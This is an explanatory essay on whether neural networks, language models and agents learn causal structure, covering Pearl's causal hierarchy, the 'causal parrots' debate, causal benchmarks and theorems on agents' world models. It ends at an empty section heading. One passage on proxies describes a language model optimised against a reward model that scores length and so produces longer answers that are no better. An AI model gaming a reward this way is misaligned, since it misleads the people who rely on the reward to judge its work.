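# Do Trained Neural Networks and Agents Learn Causal Structure?

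## Correlation, intervention and what it means to learn causal structure

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the program's outputs fit a body of data. Language models such as GPT and Claude learn to continue text. Other networks learn to label images or, as agents, to choose actions that earn a reward. Correlation is enough for much of this training. For example, a network that predicts which hospital patients will die can use anything correlated with death, whether or not it causes death. Researchers disagree about whether such networks also learn causal structure, meaning what causes what, and so what would happen if somebody intervened to change something.

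Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who built on work that the biologist Sewall Wright began in the 1920s. The basic object is the causal graph, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out, adding a variable between a direct cause and its effect can make the cause indirect. Researchers usually assume that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

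A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and some noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write each equation as v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the variable's direct causes, or "parents", and u for the noise, meaning background factors from outside the model. The model also includes a probability distribution over these factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not). The graph has arrows from gas level and igniter to flame, but it doesn't show that the two are multiplied.

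An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. In the equations, the constant x replaces whatever normally determines X, and every other equation stays the same. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it sets the flame regardless of the gas and igniter. This affects how the meat cooks but does not change the gas level. But seeing a high flame on an ordinary evening is good evidence that the gas is on. Randomised drug trials work the same way as interventions on the grill. A coin flip decides who gets the drug, which removes the arrows from usual influences like education or health insurance.

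### Exercise, age and health

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, illustrate these ideas with age, exercise and heart health. In their graph age affects both of the others and exercise affects health. Suppose, for the sake of simple arithmetic, that exercise does nothing for health at all. Half of a population is young. Of the young, 80% exercise, and of the old, 20%. Of the young, 90% are healthy whether or not they exercise, and of the old, 50%. A thousand such people look like this:

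| | Exercise | Do not exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 400, of whom 360 healthy | 100, of whom 90 healthy |
| Old | 100, of whom 50 healthy | 400, of whom 200 healthy |
| Everyone | 500, of whom 410 healthy (82%) | 500, of whom 290 healthy (58%) |

P(healthy | exercise) = 0.82 and P(healthy | no exercise) = 0.58, a gap of 24 percentage points, even though exercise has no effect on health in this example. Age produces the whole gap. It is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

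Now make everyone exercise. This cuts the arrow from age to exercise, and the exercisers become a fair sample of the population, half young and half old. The adjustment formula computes the result from the original table, without anyone having to run the experiment:

P(healthy | do(exercise)) = P(healthy | exercise, young) × P(young) + P(healthy | exercise, old) × P(old)

= 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

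The same sum for do(no exercise) also gives 0.70. Ordinary conditioning on exercise differs only in its weights, which come from the age mix among people who happen to exercise. Of these people, 80% are young, so the result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82.

The formula can be used only if age was recorded, and its answer is right only if the graph is. More generally, the variables adjusted for must block every path between exercise and health that begins with an arrow into exercise, and none of them may be an effect of exercise. If age wasn't recorded, only the bottom row of the table remains, and that row would be the same if exercise itself raised the chance of health by 24 points.

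Confounding can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if everybody took the drug, only 25% would survive, while 40% would survive if nobody took it. Doctors in the example prescribe the drug mainly for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps those resistant patients but kills the rest.

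The numbers so far can be used to answer two kinds of question. Observational questions are about which things occur together, such as how healthy people who exercise are. Interventional questions are about what would happen if we set a variable ourselves. Pearl's scheme has a third kind, the counterfactual question, about what would have happened had something been different. For example, would an old man who did not exercise and is ill be well if he had exercised? If exercise makes no difference to anybody, he would still be ill. But suppose that half of old people stay healthy only if they exercise and the other half only if they don't. This population is unrealistic, but it matches the table exactly, and a perfect randomised trial in it would also find 50% of the old healthy in both arms. Here the man must belong to the first half, so he would be well if he had exercised. No experiment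 on groups can distinguish the two cases, which is why, according to the note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, answering counterfactual questions requires the structural equations themselves, or at least some of their properties.

### What observation leaves open

In the example, we know which way the arrows point because exercise can't change a person's age. Such knowledge is seldom available. If we relabel the rows of the table "fit" and "unfit" instead of "young" and "old" and keep every number, it is natural to suppose that exercise makes people fit and fitness keeps them healthy (exercise → fitness → health). Under this chain, P(healthy | do(exercise)) is 0.82, and exercise is well worth recommending. But the same data on the same thousand people give 0.70 under a fork (exercise ← fitness → health), where fit people are more inclined to exercise and exercise has no effect on health.

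Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, explained why no amount of observational data can distinguish the chain (exercise → fitness → health) from the fork (exercise ← fitness → health) or the reversed chain (health → fitness → exercise). All three have the same testable implications, which are only that exercise and health correlate and that the correlation vanishes among people of equal fitness. Each structure can produce any set of probabilities that the others can, because P(a) × P(b | a) and P(b) × P(a | b) both equal the same joint probability.

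In a collider, two arrows meet at the middle variable. The outer variables are independent until you learn the value of the middle one, the reverse of what happens in a chain or a fork. On the grill, the arrows from gas level and igniter both point to the flame. Knowing whether the gas is on doesn't help you guess whether anyone pressed the igniter. But if the gas is on and you see no flame, you can conclude that nobody pressed it. The exercise table rules this pattern out, because exercise and health correlate in the population as a whole.

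Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs can produce the same probability distributions exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked. A set of graphs that match in this way is called a Markov equivalence class. Causal discovery, the inference of a causal graph from data, can in general recover only the class. It relies on the assumption of faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise only because two effects cancel exactly. Assuming that there are no hidden common causes also helps, because allowing for them enlarges the class, and then even the collider pattern has several explanations.

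Stronger assumptions can narrow the set of possible graphs. Knowing the time order of all the variables fixes the graph, provided there are no hidden common causes and a few technical conditions hold. Knowing that the equations are linear and the noise is not normally distributed also fixes it, again if there are no hidden common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that with this kind of assumption about the equations and noise, one can sometimes tell which of two variables causes the other from those two alone. If the equations are linear with normally distributed noise, or the variables are discrete and the form of the equations is unknown, one can still identify only the equivalence class.

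Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the difficulty is general. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, observational data almost never settle interventional questions without added assumptions, and experiments almost never settle counterfactual ones. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. For the step from observation to intervention, there are no exceptions. If the variables in the true model depend on one another, one can always build a rival model that generates exactly the same observations, but in which a single hidden factor drives every variable and intervening on one never changes another.

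The theorem guarantees only that some causal questions stay open, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against taking it as a general impossibility result. Partial knowledge of the graph is often enough to answer a causal question, as it was with age. The theorem also doesn't apply to a learner that has more than passive observations. An agent trained by reward changes things in its environment and sees what follows, and a language model's training text includes many reports of experimental results. The theorem does imply that a larger network or more purely observational data would not be enough by itself, because it already assumes that the learner knows the observational probabilities perfectly.

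### Five senses of learning causal structure

The claim that a network has learned causal structure can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

The most modest is *answering causal questions*. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes questions about causal relations that a text states or implies, questions about what an action would bring about, and counterfactual questions. A model that reads "the frost killed the crop" and names frost as the cause has shown reading comprehension, while a model that says smoking causes cancer may only be recalling a memorized fact.

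*Inferring a graph from data* is harder to fake. If the variables are called X1 to X7 and someone has shuffled the labels, the learner has no fact to remember and must work from the numbers. Observation can then identify the graph's equivalence class, but getting further requires *choosing informative interventions*. In the fitness example, suppose an experimenter can set one variable and watch the other two. Setting exercise confirms the chain if fitness responds, but if it doesn't, the fork and the reversed chain both remain possible. Setting fitness distinguishes all three, because only health responds in the chain, only exercise responds in the reversed chain, and both respond in the fork.

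A model can score well on one of these abilities and poorly on the other. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave language models samples from a hidden causal model and a small budget of interventions, then scored the submitted graph and the use of the budget separately. GPT-5.4, equipped with tools for statistical tests, scored 100% for efficiency but only 18.8% for getting the arrows right (a combined measure of how many of its arrows were correct and how many of the true ones it found). Random graphs scored 23.6% on the same measure. The efficiency score deducts points only for interventions beyond the necessary number, so a model that hardly intervenes gets full marks. A high efficiency score is therefore weak evidence of good experimentation unless the graph is also right.

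A system can also *hold a causal model internally*. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes a causal model, which contains the mechanisms needed to work out the effects of interventions, from a predictor, which gives what is likely to happen next, and a representation, which compresses raw observations into usable variables. A network trained on the exercise survey could always output the correct 82% and 58% and still be only a predictor. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers the usable criterion that a system tracks something causally only if it represents how that thing depends on do(X = x), and not just how it correlates with X. Correct answers are weak evidence of this, since a system can reach them in other ways. Better evidence comes from examining the network's internal workings, or from tests in which the correlational and causal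 answers differ.

The last sense is *acting on it*. A language model might correctly compute that exercise has no effect in the population above, yet spend a health budget on gyms when asked to allocate it. An agent might also act on causal structure without being able to state it. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small recurrent network whose only outputs were choices among variables, so it could show what it had learned about cause and effect only by choosing well.

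### Proxies, and three views of what networks learn

The distinction between seeing and doing matters for training AI systems because people usually train them on proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal because the two have been correlated. If the proxy merely correlates with the goal, it can fail once someone acts on the proxy.

Exercise in the example is such a proxy for health. If an insurer selects customers who exercise, 82% of them will be healthy, as in the survey. If it instead pays everyone to exercise, the share of people who exercise will rise from 50% to 100%, but the share who are healthy will stay at 70%. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call failures of the second kind causal Goodhart effects, after the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure "for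 control purposes". They observe that such a failure can occur even if no one misunderstood the original relationship. The action itself breaks the relationship, as when a teacher alters test scores that had been a fair measure of learning.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example closer to AI. It studies reward models, which are networks that learn to score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may learn to score length, and a language model optimised against it will then produce longer answers that are no better. Unlike a system that had learned only the correlation, one that had learned the causal structure could in principle tell that padding an answer does not improve it.

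There are three competing views of what trained networks learn. The first, which Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue for in *Causal Parrots*, is that language models recite causal facts from their training text. The second is that any sufficiently capable agent must have learned a causal model. This view rests on theorems about agents that perform well across many changed environments. The third is that a network that receives pixels or raw sensor readings cannot recover the causal variables without special data or assumptions. In the exercise table, somebody had already chosen age, exercise and health as the variables, but a network given raw data has to find the variables before it can find the arrows between them.

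## The view that language models recite causal facts

By 2023, language models often answered causal questions correctly, although they were trained mainly to predict text. This seemed to conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observation alone almost never determines what an intervention would do. Zečević and colleagues tried to explain the models' success without rejecting the theorem. They were partly motivated by a remark by Pearl, who had called large models "castles in the air".

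### Causal facts as data

Zečević and colleagues' main example is the effect of altitude on temperature. One can learn about it by measuring both in many cities and mountain ranges and running a causal discovery algorithm on the data, or by reading on Wikipedia that it gets colder as you go up. Language models learn in the second way. The training text of OPT, a model that Meta released in 2022, included more than six gigabytes of Wikipedia. From such text, a model can learn to associate the question "Does altitude affect temperature?" with the answer yes. This is a correlation between pieces of text, one of which states a causal fact. Since texts also contain false statements, Zečević and colleagues expected such a model to be right on some questions and wrong on others.

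"Causal Parrots" formalizes this idea by defining a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables are causal facts about another model rather than ordinary variables like altitude. More exactly, a model M₂ is meta with respect to M₁ if someone who only observes M₂ can answer interventional questions about M₁.

They illustrate this with chocolate. Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head (the correlation is 0.79), presumably because rich countries have more of both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if one coin lands heads and has many laureates if a second coin lands heads. A poor country has neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but among the big chocolate eaters the share is a half, since all of them are rich. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave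 the overall share at a quarter. Somebody who sees only the figures for chocolate and laureates can't tell whether that share would be a quarter or a half.

The meta model has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of the first model. In that graph, wealth has arrows to chocolate and to laureates, and no arrow joins chocolate and laureates. Anyone who sees W knows that chocolate has no effect on laureates, so the answer must be a quarter. Observing W therefore answers an interventional question without an intervention. In a language model's training text, a sentence like "eating chocolate doesn't win Nobel prizes" can serve the same purpose as W. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns learners without causal assumptions, and here the data include those assumptions.

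Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if the fact was in its training data and giving that fact as the answer minimised the training error. Proving this would require identifying the meta model behind the training text, showing that its causal facts are the best answers under the training objective, and showing that models do give those answers. They thought only the last step was feasible, and their experiments address only that.

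### What the experiments of 2023 found

"Causal Parrots" tested GPT-3, OPT and Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, and later added GPT-4. Its purest test of recital used six small datasets, each with a causal graph. It asked the models about every pair of variables in both directions and in five wordings, such as "Does X cause Y?" and "Are X and Y causally related?" The models were given no measurements, so they had to answer from memory.

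The models recalled causal facts poorly. GPT-3 scored between 0.11 and 0.47 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well its arrows match the true ones. For altitude and temperature, it drew the correct arrow under only one of the five wordings. Changing "age" to "aging" in a graph about health led GPT-3 to draw more arrows. GPT-4 scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on five of the graphs. On the sixth, it answered that predicting whether "John" would call after an earthquake required information about John, and that graph was left unscored.

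Other questions required some reasoning, such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 answered 45% of 20 such questions correctly, Luminous 50%, OPT 20% and GPT-4 100%. Always answering yes would have scored 75%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 also reached 100%, though the paper notes that it may just have copied the pattern of the examples. The paper also speculates that GPT-4 had seen an earlier version of it, including the questions, during training.

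In a last experiment, the researchers made causal facts available for lookup. They took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge, and used an OpenAI model to turn each pair and its reversed version into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. They then gave each possible arrow in a graph the same answer as the stored pair closest to it in meaning. F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.61 on a graph about driving, where the database contained a link between driving and lack of fuel, and from 0.35 to 0.46 on one about cancer, where it contained a link between smoking and cancer. It fell on the graphs about altitude and health. These results make it plausible that looking up stored facts can produce correct causal answers, but they don't show whether language models do this on their own, because the lookup was built into the experiment.

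Overall, the experiments give the conjecture little support. A model's failure to recite a fact is not evidence that its correct answers are recited. The authors largely acknowledged this, describing the models as "weak" parrots and writing that a definitive answer was not yet possible.

### Kıcıman and colleagues' reading of the same models

In the same year, Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan published *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, which was far more optimistic. They used the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 108 pairs of real-world variables where the task is to say which variable causes the other. GPT-4 got 97% right from the variables' names alone. Older algorithms did worse, but they worked from the measurements and, as *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024) points out, could not use the names. The models also did very well on counterfactual questions. This is weaker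 evidence because the questions typically remove one premise and ask what would have happened, and *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* considers them too simple to show robust reasoning.

Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the Tübingen dataset by giving them the row number and variable names of an entry and asking for the remaining columns. According to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), GPT-4 filled in 61% of the cells correctly and 25% of the rows without any error, compared with 58% and 19% for GPT-3.5. The dataset was therefore probably in the training data, but the survey stresses the large gap between reproducing a quarter of the rows and getting nearly all the causal directions right.

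This gap is evidence against GPT-4 having memorised the Tübingen dataset, but it is only weak evidence against the recital view. A model can learn how altitude affects temperature from many other web pages, and recite it without ever having seen the dataset.

Zečević and colleagues replied that the data were also a poor test, since the collection's creators don't guarantee that all its answers are correct. They cited a pair in which one variable is the week of measurement, from 1 to 14, and the other is the protein content of cows' milk. They took this as a sign that high accuracy on the pairs means little. But few texts can have discussed that pair, and anybody can get it right by noticing that milk doesn't affect the calendar. Doing so means applying general causal knowledge to a new case, which is more than reciting.

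The two groups disagreed less about the mechanism than about its value. Kıcıman and colleagues accepted that correlations among causal facts were a reasonable explanation of their results, but concluded that language models could still propose a causal graph from background knowledge, which had previously required a human expert. Both papers' evidence about capabilities is now out of date, since the newest model in either is GPT-4 from 2023.

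### What separates recital from knowledge

Zečević and colleagues grant that a model is causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right interventional fact, and that "it does not matter where" the fact comes from. This makes it hard to say what is wrong with reciting facts. They compare language models to people who know that mountains are cold, most of whom have never analysed temperature records. They reserve "understanding" for what one learns from measurements and call the rest "knowing". But if two models gave the same answer to every question about altitude, it would make no practical difference that one had learned from temperature measurements and the other from Wikipedia.

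A model that recites causal facts must therefore differ from one that has learned causal structure only on questions that nobody has answered in print. A structural causal model with ten variables needs only ten equations to answer every question about setting any of them. A reciter needs each answer separately, and there are more than 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to connect ten variables with arrows without forming a loop. In an interview with The Peterman Post, Pearl argued that faking correct causal answers would take so much memory that a system able to do it would deserve credit for real causal reasoning. He thinks today's models avoid this memory requirement because they "steal from the Internet".

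If the recital view is right, models will fail on new structures that no text describes. Pearl made a specific prediction of this kind in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023). He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen would have lived if one of them had held his fire. After some prompting, it correctly explained that the other shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl gave the answer an A+, but said that ChatGPT had no causal model and that anyone who moved on to a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure would have to start again from scratch.

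The causal parrots paper already contained some evidence against this prediction. One set of six questions used chains of made-up words, such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". Without worked examples, GPT-3 got none of them right and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 couldn't have recited the answers, because nothing about what Quab causes appears in ordinary text. However, six questions are very few, and GPT-4 only had to combine premises given in the prompt.

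A defender could respond that GPT-4 had learned the pattern "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" from text and had only filled in the blanks. That is probably true, but it changes the view a good deal. Quab counts against the conjecture that a model can only repeat particular facts. The conjecture is much harder to refute if it allows that models may also learn rules of causal inference from text and apply them to new cases, but then it is no longer clear what they lack. The remaining dispute is about how many such rules models have learned and how reliably they apply them, which later tests designed to prevent recall try to measure.

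Other researchers have tested whether models' answers are linked to their training text, as the conjecture requires. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) found that open-source models are better at answering questions about causal relations that appear more often in their training text, and that a model may judge the same relation differently when the context changes. Both findings fit recital, but the first is only a correlation, since relations that people write about often may also be easier to work out from other knowledge.

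*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* reports that GPT models tend to infer causation where there is none. A possible reason is that writers mark causes with words like "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. This bias is also what we would expect if the models had learned about causes from what people choose to write down. Qwen models, however, often make the opposite error, failing to infer a cause even when the text supports it.

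In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), models did no better at causal reasoning on texts from their training data than on new ones. This is some evidence against a simple version of the recital view. But the study can't distinguish between models that never learned the causal patterns and models that learned them and failed to use them.

### Does it follow that models "cannot be" causal?

Zečević and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a language model "is not causal and cannot be", except that it gets some causal questions right. None of the three reasons they give is sufficient to support this claim.

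They cite the causal hierarchy theorem, but their own account of meta models explains why it doesn't apply. A language model observes sentences, so the theorem limits what it can conclude about interventions on sentences, such as what would happen to other websites if somebody rewrote the Wikipedia article on altitude. Users ask about interventions on altitude, and the sentences may contain the answer. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, put the underlying premise more carefully, writing that for causality "scale is not enough" and that a learner needs either expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as data from interventions. Text contains plenty of expert knowledge.

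Another argument for this view is that language models have, by design, no explicit structural equations. But training might still produce something inside the network that works like them. The conjecture is only that correct answers minimise training error, which doesn't rule this out. A network could keep its error low by learning a compact causal model, since that is one way to get many answers right. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

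The last argument for this view is that models trained on text never see physical measurements and so can't infer anything from them. This fairly described how people used the models in 2023, but it is not a permanent limitation. A user can paste a table of measurements into the prompt, and researchers now routinely give language models data from hidden causal systems to see what they can infer from it.

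What remains is the weaker conjecture, which is a serious hypothesis about particular models.

### The view in 2025 and 2026

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tests the recital view by replacing the variable names in yes-or-no causal questions with placeholders, such as X1 for "smoking" and X2 for "cancer". The questions describe a causal graph and its probabilities in everyday terms. Renaming the variables doesn't change the correct answers, so it should not affect a model that reasons from the graph and the numbers. On interventional questions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to guessing. Nine larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, lost 6.7 points on average. For the small models, the drop was 21 points on stories about vaccines and about zero on questions that had used nonsense words from the start. Yu and Zhou conclude that, without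 familiar names or examples, current models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning.

The result is good evidence that familiar words help, but the conclusion goes too far. In the main tests the models had to answer without writing out any steps, although some of the questions require arithmetic that most people would do on paper. Even with the original names, the models scored not far above chance. Yu and Zhou found larger drops on two other benchmarks, of 30 and 18 points for the larger models, but those questions don't include a graph or any probabilities. Nobody could answer a question about what would have happened if someone had touched a hot stove after "a hot stove" was replaced with "X2".

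Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues hold a milder version of this view in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025). One of them, Amit Sharma, also co-wrote the optimistic 2023 paper. The team gave GPT-4 the name and variables of Asia, a standard test graph about lung disease, and it reproduced every arrow. In the same test on a graph about Alzheimer's disease, published after the model's training data ended, it got none right. A fuller method, which builds the graph by asking a language model one question after another, scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph.

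So memorisation had clearly inflated the earlier scores. But 0.54 is still well above zero, and a perfect score may have been unrealistic, since the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed a lot. The authors think that even a model that only recited known facts would be useful to scientists, because most new studies mix familiar variables with unfamiliar ones. When they combined the language model's suggestions with a statistical algorithm that analyses data, the score rose to 0.67.

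*DMCD* (2026), which also combines a language model with statistics, describes a case between recital and inference. One of its tests used a well-known simulation of a chemical plant, whose published causal graph labels the variables only as X1, X2 and so on. If the language model had memorised the graph, it should have been able to reproduce it from those labels. *DMCD* concludes that the model had not memorised the graph and had relied on the meaning of the variables' descriptions. An engineer who had never seen the plant would reason in much the same way, from what valves and reactors generally do.

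Pearl has partly revised his view. In the interview with Mackenzie, he said he had to reconsider his proof that observation can't answer causal questions, because he hadn't taken into account that text may contain causal information. He remains sceptical about where language models will lead, and in January 2026 he discussed with Harris (2026), in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, why he thinks they won't produce human-level general intelligence. He suggested to The Peterman Post that a system could be tested by giving it raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, letting it choose some experiments, and seeing what it finds out without any articles to draw on. He doesn't think today's language models would pass.

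## The view that capable agents must learn causal models

Pearl's proposed test would give a system raw data and see whether it can find the causes. Other researchers instead assume that an agent already makes good decisions under many different conditions, and ask what it must have learned. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that if the conditions vary enough, such an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment. Results of this type, called selection theorems, infer something about an agent's internal structure from how well it performs.

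Earlier work had shown that a causal model is enough for adapting to new conditions, but not that one is necessary. Neural networks can exploit many non-causal regularities, and by 2024 some handled a wide range of tasks although nobody had built a causal model into them.

### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision. The environment is a set of variables with a causal graph. The agent sees some of these variables, decides, and receives a utility, a number that depends on its decision and on some of the variables. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose a decision from what it sees. Its regret is the average utility it loses by not using the best possible policy. For example, suppose the utility is 1 for winning a bet and 0 for losing it. If the best policy wins 70% of the time and the agent wins 65% of the time, its regret is 0.05.

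In this setting, distribution shifts are interventions on the environment. An intervention may set a variable to a fixed value, or change its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as moving every object in an image two pixels to the left. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions. Assuming this knowledge makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without the information could also cope with it, by ignoring it. An uninformed agent must therefore know at least as much as the theorem requires of an informed one.

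Richens and Everitt describe the agent's behaviour by a policy oracle, a map that takes any shift and returns the policy the agent would use under it. They then ask what somebody could work out from the oracle alone. If the policies are optimal for every mixture of interventions, one can recover the whole causal graph of the variables that affect utility, directly or indirectly, along with all their probabilities. As with the causal hierarchy theorem, this holds for almost all environments. (An exception would be a variable that changes how much the utility varies but leaves its average exactly the same.)

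If the agent is imperfect but keeps its regret below some δ under every shift, one can recover an approximate causal model. The model may lack some of the weaker arrows, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies for any goal that depends on the same variables.

The proof relies on several assumptions. The variables must include every common cause, though the agent needn't observe them all. The decision must not affect anything in the environment that in turn affects utility, so the proof covers betting on the weather but not seeding clouds. Finally, there must be no single policy that is best in every possible environment. This excludes, for example, an agent that can see whether a person is healthy before betting on it, because that agent would bet correctly in any population without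 knowing any causes.

### How a change of decision reveals a cause

Suppose the rows of the exercise table, which covers a thousand people, are now labelled "fit" and "unfit". The survey can't distinguish the chain (exercise → fitness → health) from the fork (exercise ← fitness → health). An agent then bets on whether a person it can't see is healthy or ill, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if not. It always makes the best bet, whichever structure is true, and we see only its bets.

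We first announce that everyone in the population now exercises. The agent bets "healthy", which tells us only that p = P(healthy | do(exercise)) is at least one half. So we mix in a second intervention that would make it bet the other way. With probability q the person comes from the exercising population, and with probability 1 − q we make the person ill. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. Betting "healthy" now wins with probability q × p, and betting "ill" wins with probability 1 − q × p. The two bets are equally good when

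q = 1 / (2p)

If we lower q gradually from 1, the agent switches from "healthy" to "ill" at this point, so we can solve for p. A switch at q = 5/7, or about 0.71, gives p = 0.70. We then do the same for a population in which nobody exercises.

| | Fork (exercise has no effect) | Chain (exercise works through fitness) |
|---|---|---|
| P(healthy \| do(exercise)) | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Agent switches at q = | 0.71 | 0.61 |
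| P(healthy \| do(no exercise)) | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Agent switches at q = | 0.71 | 0.86 |

If the agent switches at 0.71 both times, exercise makes no difference to health and we can rule out the chain. In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) work through a case with the same arithmetic and first switch, at 5/7. There the second probability is 0.1 instead of 0.7, so the variable they set is a cause.

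With more variables, the same method identifies direct causes. In the chain, changing exercise changes the odds of health, but not if we also hold fitness fixed, so the arrow into health must come from fitness. The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect utility and works back through their causes, using the probabilities already recovered at each step. Most causal discovery methods measure how each of many variables responds to an intervention. This method observes only the agent's decision, yet it recovers relations among variables that we and the agent may never observe.

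We can estimate p less precisely from an imperfect agent. If its regret can be as high as 0.05 and p is 0.70, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so our estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.74. This range is still narrow enough to distinguish 0.70 from 0.82. With a regret of up to 0.10, some agents would bet in a way that fits both the fork and the chain. Richens and Everitt ran their procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and showed that it can recover the graph from imperfect decisions.

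The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If an agent's behaviour determines the causal graph, then the data it learned from, together with any assumptions built into the training, must determine the graph too. A network trained only on the exercise survey isn't guaranteed to bet well once everyone exercises, because the survey fits both structures. In slides from 2024, the research group Causal Incentives draws the same conclusion, that an agent can't generalise if its causal model is impossible to learn, but adds that varied training conditions give it an incentive to learn one.

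### Agents that pursue many goals

The second main result keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent sees which state it is in, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. They define a world model as an approximation of these transition probabilities.

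A goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

The proof again looks for a switch. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to find this number from the agent's choices. We ask the agent to press the button ten times and let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them. "More than r" is the better choice as long as r is 6 or less, and "at most r" is better from 7 upwards. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which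 is 7, so the probability must be about 0.7. Longer sequences give finer estimates. In general, the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) at depth 51 reveals the probability to within 0.1. So does an agent at depth 201 that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one. An agent that can reach long goals must therefore have learned a good model, even if it often fails. For rare events, the bound is much looser relative to the probability. For P = 0.01, the perfect agent at depth 51 could be off by 0.02, twice the probability itself, so it need not have learned that the event can happen.

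The bound guarantees nothing for an agent that fails completely at some goals, as real agents do. To see how much this matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents of varying skill in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with goal depth at about the rate in the formula. This is encouraging for the theorem's relevance, although the environment was tiny.

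This requirement does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. An agent choosing between two buttons to open a door immediately needs to know only which button is more likely to work. It would press the same one whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that even an agent that is optimal for all one-step goals may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They constructed such an agent whose behaviour is consistent with any value from 0 to 1.

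A world model in this sense also contains less information than a causal model. Suppose that when a robot switches on a boiler, the next state has a hot radiator and a warm room. The robot can use the transition probabilities to predict the results of its own actions and plan for any goal. But they don't show whether the radiator warms the room or the room warms the radiator, because almost any set of transition probabilities is consistent with either direction. The robot would need to know the direction only if something else changed, for example if somebody kept the radiator cold. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

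### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

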